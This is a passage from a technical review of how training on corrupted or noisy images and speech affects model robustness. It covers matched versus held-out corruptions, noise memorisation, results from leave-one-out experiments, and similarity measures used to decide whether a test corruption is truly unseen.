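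| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Interleaved noise, f = 0.4 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Interleaved noise, f = 1.0 | 25.6 | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| Interleaved noise, f = 2.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| Interleaved noise, no rescaling | 27.6 | 43.1 | 41.8 |

Noise lowered the error on both clean and corrupted images when the updates were small. With larger updates, the error on corrupted images kept falling, but the error on clean images rose above that of ordinary training, which is the usual trade-off. More frequent noisy epochs had a similar effect. One noisy epoch after every five to ten clean ones gave the best results, and much rarer noise made almost no difference. These results are compatible with the many studies in which noisy training lowered clean accuracy, since those studies may have used more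 noise.

The improvement on clean images is small. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.8 points, and each of the two error rates has a standard error of about 0.3, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The evidence is stronger for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) lowered the clean error from 25.8% to 25.1%, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Wiemann and colleagues used f = 0.4 throughout because it was roughly the best value in each case, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit. The best type of noise also depended on the architecture. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gained 0.6 points from Gaussian noise and only 0.1 from salt-and-pepper noise.

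To explain why noise might help on clean images, they approximate the average loss on a noisy image. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it is

average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) · tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The second term is large when the loss curves sharply around the image. Minimising the sum therefore favours models whose answers change little when pixels change a little, and such models often generalise better. Salt-and-pepper noise adds another term, which depends on the slope of the loss and counts high-contrast pixels most. The approximation is only reliable for small changes, however, and some of the experiments replaced 65% of the pixels.

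The order of clean and noisy training examples matters as well as their proportion. In one run that alternated ten clean epochs with five noisy ones, accuracy on clean test images fell sharply whenever a noisy phase began and then recovered, so a score can depend on the phase in which training stops. When the run ended in a noisy phase, the model was more accurate on noisy images than one trained only on noisy images. Clean examples can therefore be worth including even if every test image is noisy, although this result comes from a single run of each schedule.

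### Severity

If the test severity is known, the obvious choice is to train at the same severity, and this was roughly optimal in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. In its experiments, a small network trained on images of handwritten digits in which each pixel was replaced by a random value with probability p. There were no clean training images, so a = 0.

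At every level of training noise, the network was most accurate on clean test images, even when it had not trained on any. With 80% of the pixels replaced in the training images, accuracy on clean images was still about 70% or more on three datasets of simple pictures. A model can therefore do well on clean data without training on clean data, because removing noise makes the task easier.

The paper also derives how much signal survives when the corruption is very heavy. In that case, a wide network in effect compares each test image with the average training image of each class. Averaging many images cancels much of the noise, and the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to

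(1 − p)² · d · N/C,

where d is the number of pixels, N the number of training images and C the number of classes. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 halves 1 − p, so it takes four times as many training images to keep the ratio the same. The score after training at a high severity thus partly reflects the size of the training set. Two benchmarks with the same corruption levels could give quite different results for this reason alone.

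Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared training at severity 2 with training at severity 5 on their traffic signs. In snow, the results roughly followed the rule that training and test severity should match. For two of their training methods, classifiers trained at severity 5 were two to three points more accurate in the heaviest snow. In light snow, training at severity 2 gave better calibration, meaning the classifier's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. For one method, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at test severity 2 was 3.6 percentage points after training at severity 2 and 4.1 after training at severity 5.

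Rain broke the rule. These are the accuracies in the heaviest rain:

| Training method | Trained at severity 2 | Trained at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample of generated rain per picture | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Search for the rain that most confuses the classifier | 70.2% | 62.8% |

Training on the heaviest rain was about seven points worse than training on light rain, and with random samples it barely beat training on clear pictures, at 57.9%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the corruption, but they do not establish why. Heavy generated rain may hide too much of the sign for the classifier to learn from it. "Severity 5" may also mean different amounts of rain in training and testing, because the training number is a setting of the generative model and the test number is a level defined by the benchmark.

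Interpreting a matched score requires knowing whether the training severities were below, equal to or above those in the test. Rain is a seen perturbation for a model trained on light rain, but the model's score in heavy rain also depends on how well it extrapolates to higher severities. Hirsch's description of Aurora-4 is a good example of what to report because it gives the full range of SNRs for both training and test.

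### Fresh noise, fixed copies and real recordings

Researchers can corrupt each training example once and save the result, or add new noise each time the example is used. Aurora-4 uses the first approach, so every research group trains on the same data and results are easier to compare. But each utterance always comes with the same noise, so a model may lower its training loss by learning these particular combinations. Wiemann and colleagues use the second approach and draw a new random pattern in each noisy epoch. Longer training therefore adds more noise patterns, but the number of clean images stays the same.

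This choice affects what a matched score measures. After training on a fixed copy, the score measures how well the model generalises from one noise sample per example to new samples of the same noise. After training on fresh noise, the model is used to new noise samples, so the test differs from training mainly in the underlying clean content. A low score after training on a fixed copy may therefore reflect too few noise samples rather than a limit of the model.

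Real recordings are always fixed copies, since nobody can record the same sentence again with only the noise changed. But they capture how noise changes the way people speak, which adding noise to a quiet recording does not. *CENSREC-3* (Fujimoto, Takeda and Nakamura, 2006) notes that people in noisy places speak louder or shout, which also changes the pitch, speed and other features of their speech. Its benchmark therefore uses Japanese speech recorded in moving cars at three driving speeds, with disturbances such as fans, music and open windows.

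CENSREC-3 has six combinations of training and test data, ranging from well matched to highly mismatched. In one highly mismatched combination, the recogniser trains on speech from a headset microphone in a stationary car and is tested on speech from a ceiling microphone in a moving car.

The well-matched combinations use the same microphone and broadly the same setting for training and testing, but their tests still contain unseen perturbations. All of the training speech comes from cars that were idling or driving slowly with the windows closed and the fan and music off. The test adds open windows, the fan, music and high-speed driving. At the ceiling microphone, the average SNR was 18.2 dB for idling and 11.3 dB for slow driving in the training data, but 0.9 dB for fast driving with open windows in the test. Scores from these combinations are therefore partly matched and partly held-out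 by the definitions above.

### One corruption per example or several

Real conditions often combine several perturbations, such as a poor microphone on a noisy street. A model trained on each one separately may still fail on the combination. In Aurora-4, three-eighths of the multi-condition training utterances have both added noise and a different microphone, as do six of the 14 test sets. If the training data had only included these perturbations separately, those six sets would have tested unseen combinations of seen perturbations, and calling the scores fully matched would be misleading.

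Designers can also generate several corrupted versions of an example and train on the hardest. In one method tested by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the generative model produces ten versions of each picture, and the classifier trains on the one with the highest loss. Another method searches for a difficult version in ten steps, each of which increases the loss. Both methods change the weights w_u during training, because corruptions that the classifier handles badly appear more often.

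The benefit of concentrating on hard examples varied even between two types of weather on the same data set. In the heaviest snow, there was no clear difference between classifiers trained at severity 5 with one random version (76.1%), the hardest of ten (76.2%) and the step-by-step search (75.8%). In the heaviest rain, the search beat random versions by 4.1 points after training at severity 2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2).

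### What a matched score measures

Matched scores are common in robustness research. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 computer vision studies from a search that ran to July 2021. Of these, 18 included corruptions in training, and in 10 of those 18 the training and test corruptions appeared to match. Another 33 studies used known corruptions only in the evaluation. So the clean-only protocol was more common, but about a fifth of all the studies probably reported matched scores.

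Drenkow and colleagues think that testing a model on the same corruptions it was trained on is unlikely to assess its robustness to rare events fairly. They argue that there are too many kinds of rare conditions to describe adequately in advance. A designer who trains and tests a model on fog prepares it for one of these conditions but learns little about how it will handle the rest. They therefore recommend keeping all corruptions out of training and validation and using them only in the final evaluation.

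A matched score is an ordinary in-distribution result because it measures performance on new examples of the kind the model trained on. If corruption u was part of training, the average test loss on u estimates, on new images, one term of the training mixture's loss L(f), which the model was directly trained to reduce. With more training data, the loss on new examples should approach the loss on the training examples, just as it does for clean photographs. A held-out corruption has no term in L(f), so reducing L(f) does not guarantee a lower loss on that corruption. Any success must come from a similarity between the corruptions or from something more general that the model learned, and training on one type of noise often fails to help with another.

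A matched score also depends on the designer's weights. Increasing w_u for fog would probably raise the score in fog and lower it somewhat in other conditions, without making the architecture any better at handling unfamiliar ones. This is a problem when researchers compare models trained on different mixtures.

Matched scores are still useful when the conditions of use are known. For example, the recommendation to keep all corruptions out of training is too strict for a carmaker that can record speech in its own cars, because it needs a product that works in those cars, not a measurement of general robustness. The carmaker does need test data with the same mix of speeds, fan settings and open windows that drivers will encounter, because the average score over a different mix could be far from the system's performance in use.

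Matched scores also provide a baseline for held-out scores. On Aurora-2, the noise-trained recogniser had a 13.7% error rate on set B, but the benchmark has no training set with the set B noises. These results therefore cannot separate errors that arose because the noises were new from errors that would remain after training on them. Leave-one-out training, which holds out each corruption in turn, can provide error rates for the same noise with and without training on it.

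However, a matched score cannot replace a clean-only score for choosing a method. Segura and colleagues' noise-removal technique nearly halved the error rate of the recogniser trained on clean data, but raised the error rate of the one trained on noisy data from 13.6% to 15.8%.

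## What models learn from corrupted examples: memorised noise or general robustness

A model that trains on noisy examples may learn to tolerate noise in general, or it may learn the particular noise samples or noise statistics of its training set and rely on them. Researchers call the second outcome noise memorisation. The model's matched score rises in both cases.

Published results seem to conflict on whether training on corrupted examples gives models general robustness. Some networks trained on one kind of noise did little better than guessing on another kind, while others became more accurate even on corruptions that look nothing like noise.

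### Noise samples, noise statistics and severity

A model can memorise exact noise samples, such as a ten-second recording of a crowd that recurs throughout the training set. It can learn the statistics of a noise type, for instance that corrupted pixels are always pure black or pure white. It can also adapt to one severity of corruption and do badly at others. Each of these needs its own test, always with new photographs or sentences so that overfitting to the clean content doesn't affect the results.

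| What the model may have memorised | What the test changes | Sign of memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise samples | New samples of the same noise at the same severity | Higher accuracy with the training samples than with new ones |
| Statistics of a noise type | Another type of noise at a similar severity | Much lower accuracy than a model trained on the other type |
| Severity | Higher and lower severities of the same noise, including none | Accuracy that peaks near the training severity and falls when the noise gets weaker |

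The test for noise statistics needs a reference model because the new noise may simply be harder. If u is a perturbation outside the training set T, the benefit that carries over to it is

carry-over = [S(T, {u}) − S(∅, {u})] / [S({u}, {u}) − S(∅, {u})].

The carry-over is 1 if training on T helps as much as training on u itself, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it does harm. In the invented fog scores given earlier, training on noise and blur recovers 8 points, compared with 30 for training on fog, so the carry-over is about 0.27.

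The severity test relies on the task being easier when the noise is weaker. The networks trained on heavily corrupted digits passed it because they did best on clean images.

### Reused recordings in speech separation

Speech separation systems try to isolate a voice from background noise, for example in a hearing aid. *Comparing the influence of spectro-temporal integration in computational speech segregation* (Bentsen, May and colleagues, 2016) points out that earlier studies trained and tested systems on the same short noise recording. A system could therefore learn all the characteristics of that recording, and its score revealed little about how it would perform on a new recording of the same place. *Requirements for the evaluation of computational speech segregation systems* (May and Dau, 2014) found that the variation of the noise in training and testing determines how well such a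 system can perform. Two groups with the same algorithm could report quite different results if one used a longer or more varied recording.

May and Gerkmann (2014), in *Generalization of Supervised Learning for Binary Mask Estimation*, separated the effect of new samples from the effect of new noise types. Their systems divide a recording into small units of time and frequency and label each one as mostly speech or mostly noise. The score is the share of speech units a system finds minus the share of noise units it mistakes for speech.

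They cut each noise recording in half and used one half for training and the other for testing, so memorising samples could not raise the matched score. Then they trained on three noises and tested on a fourth. The four noises were a steady noise with the spectrum of speech, a fluctuating noise that imitates several talkers, noise from a car factory and noise from the cockpit of an F-16.

The trained classifier scored lower on noises missing from its training data, most clearly on the fluctuating one. May and Gerkmann compared it with a method that makes only general statistical assumptions about speech and noise and needs no training except to choose a threshold. On the other three unfamiliar noises, this simpler method did slightly better than the classifier, so those assumptions were more useful there than what the classifier had learned about particular sounds.

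A telephone line or an echoing room also made the basic classifier perform worse, but it recovered almost completely when May and Gerkmann divided the signal in each frequency band by its median. This removes differences in overall level, which a filter or a louder background introduces. It doesn't remove differences in how a noise fluctuates over time, and unseen noises remained a problem. The experiment used only four noises and 60 test sentences.

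### Networks that beat people on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) provide the best-known evidence that models memorise noise statistics, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that people and networks could do the same task. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

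Geirhos and colleagues trained 20 networks from scratch, all with nearly the same architecture as ResNet-50:

- Nine trained on a single type of image for 100 passes through the data. One of them saw ordinary colour photographs, and the others saw greyscale, low-contrast, blurred, high-pass filtered, phase-scrambled or rotated images, or images with salt-and-pepper or uniform noise.
- Nine trained for 200 passes on uniform noise in combination with another type.
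- Two trained for 200 passes on every type except one, which was uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other.

The specialists consistently beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on, though there were no human data for salt-and-pepper noise. On other distortions, training on a single type helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others. The most striking failure involved salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

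Training on a wider variety of corruptions hardly helped with unseen noise. The two networks trained on all types but one reached high accuracy on the eight types they had seen, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise. The network trained on colour photographs was also close to chance on both noises, so training on the other types gave at most about an eighth of the improvement that came from training on the noise itself.

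The networks trained on uniform noise and another distortion did improve, including on a few distortions they had not seen, but they had trained for twice as long. Geirhos and colleagues found that longer training also improved accuracy on uniform noise alone, so the second distortion may have contributed little.

The design rules out two of the three kinds of memorisation, leaving only memorisation of the noise type's statistics. The networks received newly distorted images throughout training, so they could not rely on particular noise samples. Training severities were drawn at random from the levels used in the tests, so the test severities were not new to the networks.

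Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The network that had not seen uniform noise had trained on greyscale images, low contrast and salt-and-pepper noise, but only separately. Some of its failure may come from encountering several changes at once.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training on distorted images may not be enough for general robustness, because nobody can train on every possible distortion. They also argue that better generalisation must be possible, since people coped with many distortions they had never seen in that exact form. But the comparison with people is imperfect, because a lifetime of seeing through rain, darkness and dirty windows has also trained them on varied distortions.

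### Leaving out one of 31 corruptions

In *MNIST-C*, a corrupted version of a standard set of handwritten digits, Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran a larger leave-one-out experiment. They took a small network that had been trained only on clean digits and used 31 corruptions, ranging from noise and blur to rotation and superimposed lines. For each corruption, they trained the network further on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out.

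Training on the other 30 corruptions raised average accuracy on the left-out corruption from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 gave 98.0%, so the other 30 closed about a sixth of the gap. This is a weak result for such a varied training set, especially as many of the left-out corruptions closely resembled others in it. For example, the network trained without shot noise was still trained on impulse noise and speckle noise.

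Mu and Gilmer published separate results for 15 of the corruptions, and these vary much more than the average suggests. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of them.

| Left-out corruption | Clean training | Training on the other 30 | Training on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (shifted digit) | 56.3 | 87.4 | 99.1 |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2 | 74.0 | 99.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 99.3 |
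| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 99.4 |
| Stripe (inverted band) | 91.5 | 75.4 | 99.3 |

The carry-over is 0.73 for translation and about −2 for the stripe, where training on other corruptions lowered accuracy by twice as many points as training on the stripe itself would have raised it. Accuracy improved on nine of the 15 corruptions and fell on six. Average accuracy on the 14 corruptions other than translation fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%. Translation probably benefited from rotation, shearing and other geometric changes in the training set. But training on a similar corruption doesn't always help. The network became worse at handling an inverted stripe even though its training set included a corruption that inverts the whole image.

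Accuracy in this experiment was already high before the extra training, which limited the possible gain on some corruptions. For shot noise, the possible gain was less than one point.

### Single corruptions in video

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) repeated the specialist experiment with video in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*. They took 40 classes of human actions from Kinetics, a large collection of short clips, and trained 12 copies of one network, each on a different corruption at severity 3. Some corruptions, such as fog or rain, affect single frames, while others, such as motion blur and data lost in transmission, involve several.

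They then tested every copy on all 12 corruptions at five severities. Nine of the 12 copies had a lower average accuracy than the same network trained on clean video, which scored 65.8%. These averages favour the copies trained on corrupted video because each includes the corruption that the copy was trained on. Excluding that corruption from both averages puts ten of the 12 below the clean-trained model.

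The exceptions involve corruptions that closely resemble others in the test. Two of the 12 corruptions are different settings of the same video compression. Training on one raised accuracy on the other from 70.4% to 73.4%, three-quarters of the gain from training on that setting directly. Training on random bit errors even gave higher accuracy on lost data packets (75.1%) than training on lost packets did (73.0%).

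Training on foggy video had the worst results. It raised accuracy in fog from 39.0% to 55.7%, but lowered it on clean video from 78.9% to 41.6%. This model was 14 points more accurate in fog than on clean video, so it clearly failed the severity test. Five other models were also more accurate on the corruption they were trained on than on clean video, four of them by less than five points.

Yi and colleagues corrupted every training video. If they had included some clean clips, the model trained on fog would probably have kept more of its clean accuracy, and therefore some accuracy on mild corruptions. The experiment shows that training only on a single corruption generalises badly, but it doesn't show that corrupted examples are useless.

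Yi and colleagues also trained a network with Gaussian noise on a larger set of 200 classes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised accuracy on shot noise from 47.7% to 61.9% and in rain from 45.8% to 50.6%, but lowered it on the other ten corruptions. Average accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.1%, and to 43.8% with stronger noise. The largest losses were in fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues had also seen accuracy fall in fog when they added Gaussian noise to small photographs. Yi and colleagues suggest that separate random noise in each frame adds false movement to the video. They did not test this, which they could have done by using the same noise in every frame of a clip.

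### Noise training that carries over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) came to a much more favourable conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. They repeated this with different noise strengths and tested each network on ImageNet-C.

Because Gaussian noise is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, Rusak and colleagues also report average accuracy without the noise family. Training on Gaussian noise at the best strength, a standard deviation of 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1, raised accuracy on the remaining corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training on speckle noise gave a smaller gain on the remaining corruptions, to 44.5%.

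They also measured how much noise each network tolerates. For each test image, they increased the noise until the network made a mistake, then took the median size of the noise at that point. A higher number means more tolerance. In the table, the "five strengths" are the Gaussian noise levels in ImageNet-C, and "worst-case noise" is explained below.

| Training | Accuracy without noise corruptions (%) | Gaussian noise tolerated | Uniform noise tolerated | Worst-case noise tolerated |
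|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 42.3 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, one strength (0.5) | 47.1 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 45.2 | 130.1 | 130.7 | 24.0 |
| Worst-case noise | 47.7 | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Tolerance to Gaussian noise carried over completely to uniform noise, while results between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise were near chance. However, Gaussian and uniform noise are more alike, since both shift every pixel independently.

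A network's tolerance to the noise it was trained on can be a misleading guide to its general robustness. Of the two Gaussian-trained networks, the one trained with five noise strengths tolerated far more Gaussian noise but was less accurate on other corruptions and less protected against worst-case noise.

The worst-case noise comes from a second network, the generator, which learns to produce the noise that is hardest for the classifier to handle. It must generate each pixel's noise independently and keep the overall noise at a fixed size. The two networks train in alternation, so the classifier keeps training on new kinds of noise. Rusak and colleagues found that the classifier also needed continued training on earlier kinds, so they filled a fifth of each training batch with noise from previous versions of the generator. Without this earlier noise, accuracy on corruptions other than noise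 fell from 47.7% to 46.5%. This suggests that the classifier partly learned to handle specific noise distributions, and lost some of that ability when they disappeared from training.

Even the best of these gains are moderate. One network classifies 76% of clean images correctly but only 47.7% of corrupted ones. Rusak and colleagues also note that other methods handle motion blur and zoom blur better.

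### Large noise collections and randomised robot scenes

Speech researchers have tried to prevent memorisation by training on far more noise recordings. In *Large-scale training to increase speech intelligibility for hearing-impaired listeners in novel noises*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained a speech separation network on 10,000 noises and tested it on new recordings of a cafeteria and of many people talking. Hearing-impaired listeners understood substantially more of the sentences after the network had processed them. All the training mixtures had an SNR of −2 dB, but the benefit also appeared at 0 and 5 dB. Any memorisation of the training noises or their severity therefore did not prevent the network from helping listeners. Some of the 10,000 noises probably resembled a crowded room, so the result is stronger evidence of robustness to new recordings than to entirely new types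 of sound.

To find out what kind of collection works, Rehr and Gerkmann (2020), in *SNR-Based Features and Diverse Training Data for Robust DNN-Based Speech Enhancement*, compared three:

| Noise collection | Content | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hu | 115 short sounds from many settings | 14 minutes |
| CHiME 3 | Long recordings from a bus, a café, a pedestrian area and a street junction | 8.5 hours |
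| Freesound | 282 longer recordings from many settings | 13.5 hours |

They mixed each collection with the same two hours of speech to make 100 hours of training data, then tested the networks on noises from outside all three collections, including a vacuum cleaner, a propeller plane and an F-16. With ordinary inputs, networks trained on the Hu collection scored considerably worse than the others on standard measures of speech quality and intelligibility.

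Training on CHiME 3, which has 8.5 hours of recordings from four places, worked better than training on the Hu collection, which has 14 minutes from many. A likely reason is that the Hu collection has to be repeated more than 400 times to fill 100 hours, compared with about 12 times for CHiME 3, and a network can memorise recordings that are repeated so often. The experiment does not prove this, because Rehr and Gerkmann did not compare accuracy on the training recordings with accuracy on new ones from the same settings.

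Networks trained on CHiME 3 scored about as well on average as those trained on Freesound, but in vacuum cleaner noise some of them let through bursts of sound when nobody was speaking. Vacuum cleaner noise has a different spectrum from bus or café noise. Rehr and Gerkmann conclude that reliable performance in new conditions requires a large and varied collection of training noise.

They also found that a change to the input can do some of the work of a larger collection. A conventional algorithm first estimates the energy of the speech, Λ_s, and of the noise, Λ_n, at each frequency. The network then receives the logarithms of two ratios,

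Λ_s / Λ_n and |Y|² / Λ_n,

where |Y|² is the energy of the noisy recording. If the whole recording becomes louder, both ratios stay the same. Dividing by the noise estimate also removes much of what distinguishes one steady noise from another.

With these inputs, the networks did about equally well after training on any of the three collections. Rehr and Gerkmann plotted the networks' internal activity. When a simple network received the ordinary recording and a noise estimate, its activity formed a separate cluster for each type of noise. When it received the ratios instead, the clusters disappeared. A larger recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier sound, lost most of this clustering even without the ratios, but only if it had trained on one of the two large collections.

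Robotics researchers use a similar approach called domain randomisation, in which they randomly vary features of simulated scenes such as lighting, textures and clutter. RoboTwin 2.0 reports that policies given randomised simulated data did better in real scenes they had not seen. A real cluttered table is not a wholly unseen perturbation for a policy trained on simulated clutter, but the result is still useful because moving from simulation to reality also changes much else, including the camera image and the way objects move. Simulated demonstrations also give a policy more practice at its task, so isolating the effect of randomisation requires a comparison with the same number of demonstrations from plain scenes.

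### What could reconcile the results

Rusak and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to noise strength. They argue that very strong noise makes a network overfit to the noise distribution, while images with very weak noise are too similar to clean ones to teach it anything. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much higher noise levels. This explanation has the most direct support of any, because Rusak and colleagues varied only the noise strength and found a clear optimum.

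Noise strength may not explain the whole difference. In their main comparison, Geirhos and colleagues used uniform noise that shifts each pixel by up to 0.35 in either direction. Its standard deviation is 0.35/√3, or about 0.2, which is well below the optimum of 0.5. But the images had only 30% of their contrast left, so relative to the picture the noise was as strong as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.67 at full contrast, which is only somewhat above the optimum. The training images did include much stronger noise, with up to 95% of pixels replaced in the salt-and-pepper case. Repeating the 2018 experiment with a lower maximum noise level would show how much the stronger noise mattered.

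The video results are also hard to explain by noise strength alone. Yi and colleagues tried two fairly low noise levels, and even the lower one reduced average accuracy. If any noise level is useful for video, it may be lower still.

The studies also differ in how much clean data they used. Rusak and colleagues used clean examples for half of their training data, while the specialist models of Geirhos and of Yi saw only distorted data. Wiemann and colleagues, who kept about five-sixths of their training data clean, also found that training with Gaussian noise reduced errors on corruptions other than noise. Both this study and Rusak's support mixing in clean data, but neither compared different shares of clean images at the noise strength that worked best for Rusak. A shortage of clean examples also can't explain why networks trained on eight types of image, including ordinary photographs,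 failed on a ninth.

Variety matters in speech, but the image results show that the number of corruptions is a poor measure of it. Training on thirty corruptions gave Mu and Gilmer almost no average gain, and training on five noise strengths transferred less well than training on one. In speech, every background sound adds to the voice, so thousands of recordings can cover the range of likely noises fairly densely. Image corruptions such as fog, rotation and an inverted stripe change an image in unrelated ways, and a network can learn to handle each separately. This would also explain why gains in the video experiment were largest between similar corruptions, and why training on Aurora-2's noises helped so much with new noises of similar spectrum. This explanation remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied the number of corruptions and their similarity independently.

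Pretraining on clean data does not seem to be enough. Rusak and colleagues started from a pretrained network and Geirhos and colleagues did not, so pretraining could plausibly explain their different results. But Mu and Gilmer also trained their network fully on clean digits before adding corruptions, and saw little benefit. In the 2026 study of vision transformers described earlier, further training an existing classifier on blur did not help with noise, or vice versa.

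The evidence on model size is weaker still. Rehr and Gerkmann tested a recurrent network that depended less on the type of noise than their simple network did. It had about twice as many parameters, but it also had a different design, so size may not explain the difference. Most of the other experiments used ResNet-50 or smaller models, which are tiny compared with the vision-language models of 2026. These experiments are difficult to repeat on the larger models because a leave-one-out test only works if the left-out corruption is also missing from the pretraining data.

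## Checking that the test perturbations are really unseen

Leaving a test corruption out of the list of training augmentations doesn't guarantee that it is unseen, because other augmentations may resemble it, as Mintun and colleagues showed in their motion-blur experiment. The corruption may also have appeared in the pretraining data, which the list doesn't cover.

### Measuring how similar two transformations are

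To compare transformations without relying on their names, Mintun and colleagues started from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with standard augmentation only. The network's last hidden layer turns each image x into a list of numbers, g(x), called its features. They describe a transformation t by the average change it makes to these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)].

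Two transformations are similar if their values of f are close together, even if they alter individual pixels in quite different ways.

An augmentation method produces many different random transformations, and the distance between their average f and that of a corruption is a poor guide to whether the corruption is unseen. Mintun and colleagues showed this in a small experiment, in which they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate stayed low until almost none was left. A few similar training examples were enough to keep the error low, probably because networks are good at memorising rare examples.

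They therefore measure the distance from the corruption to the closest augmentation, not the average one. If A is a large random sample of transformations from augmentation method a, the minimal sample distance between a and corruption c is

d(a, c) = min over t in A of ‖f(t) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. In practice, they drew 100,000 transformations for A and averaged over 100 images and 100 versions of the corruption.

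To test the measure, they took nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and used every possible subset as an augmentation method, giving 512 methods. They trained a network with each method and compared its error on each corruption with the minimal sample distance from the method to that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. Networks therefore tended to do better on corruptions that resembled something in their training.

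The measure worked badly for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much between ordinary images for the features to represent it well. Features from a different network gave similar results, with the same three corruptions scoring lowest.

### A test set of dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation methods do well on ImageNet-C because their transformations resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions of other kinds. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, and generated 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. A candidate qualified only if a network trained with standard augmentation had nearly the same average error on it as on ImageNet-C. They then formed ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") from the ten corruptions that contributed most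 to the distance from ImageNet-C, including a checkerboard pattern, sine waves and sparkles. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how other augmentation methods performed on the new set.

The table shows ResNet-50 error rates in per cent. The last two columns give the improvement over standard augmentation, calculated from these rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
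|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new set, and some lost nearly all of it. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the image, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but was 4.2 points worse on the new set. It kept about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about three-fifths. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial (worst-case) noise method, which had looked like one of the better ways to obtain general robustness, kept about two-fifths.

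The new corruptions are not simply harder than the original ones. By design, models trained with standard augmentation have almost the same error on both sets. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for robustness. Three did better on the new set, one did about equally well and one was 1.1 points worse.

Even on the new set, some of the gains came from familiar-looking corruptions. The adversarial noise method cut the error on blue noise, a fine-grained noise pattern, from 68.6% to 35.8%, but its average gain on the other nine corruptions was only about 0.6 points. Blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may have missed this because one has dark pixels and the other bright ones. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, the error would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment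 and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for standard augmentation.

The methods that mix many kinds of transformation generally kept more of their gains than Patch Gaussian did. A broad mixture is more likely to include a transformation close to a new corruption, and another experiment suggests that this transformation doesn't have to appear often in training. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small fixed subsets of AugMix's transformations. Choosing the transformations closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by only about one point over ordinary AugMix, even though they then appeared constantly in training. Choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points.

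Mintun and colleagues compare ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types to a test set with only 15 examples, which developers could easily overfit. Developers therefore need separate, dissimilar sets of corruptions for tuning and final testing. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra validation corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C unsuitable because they resemble the test corruptions too closely.

### The overlapping score

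The minimal sample distance predicts whether training on one transformation will help with another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measure this benefit directly in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. For each pair of corruptions, they train three networks with the same architecture and settings: m₀ on clean images only, m₁ on clean images and images with corruption 1, and m₂ on clean images and images with corruption 2. Half of each training batch for m₁ and m₂ is corrupted. They then test all three networks on clean images and on images with each corruption.

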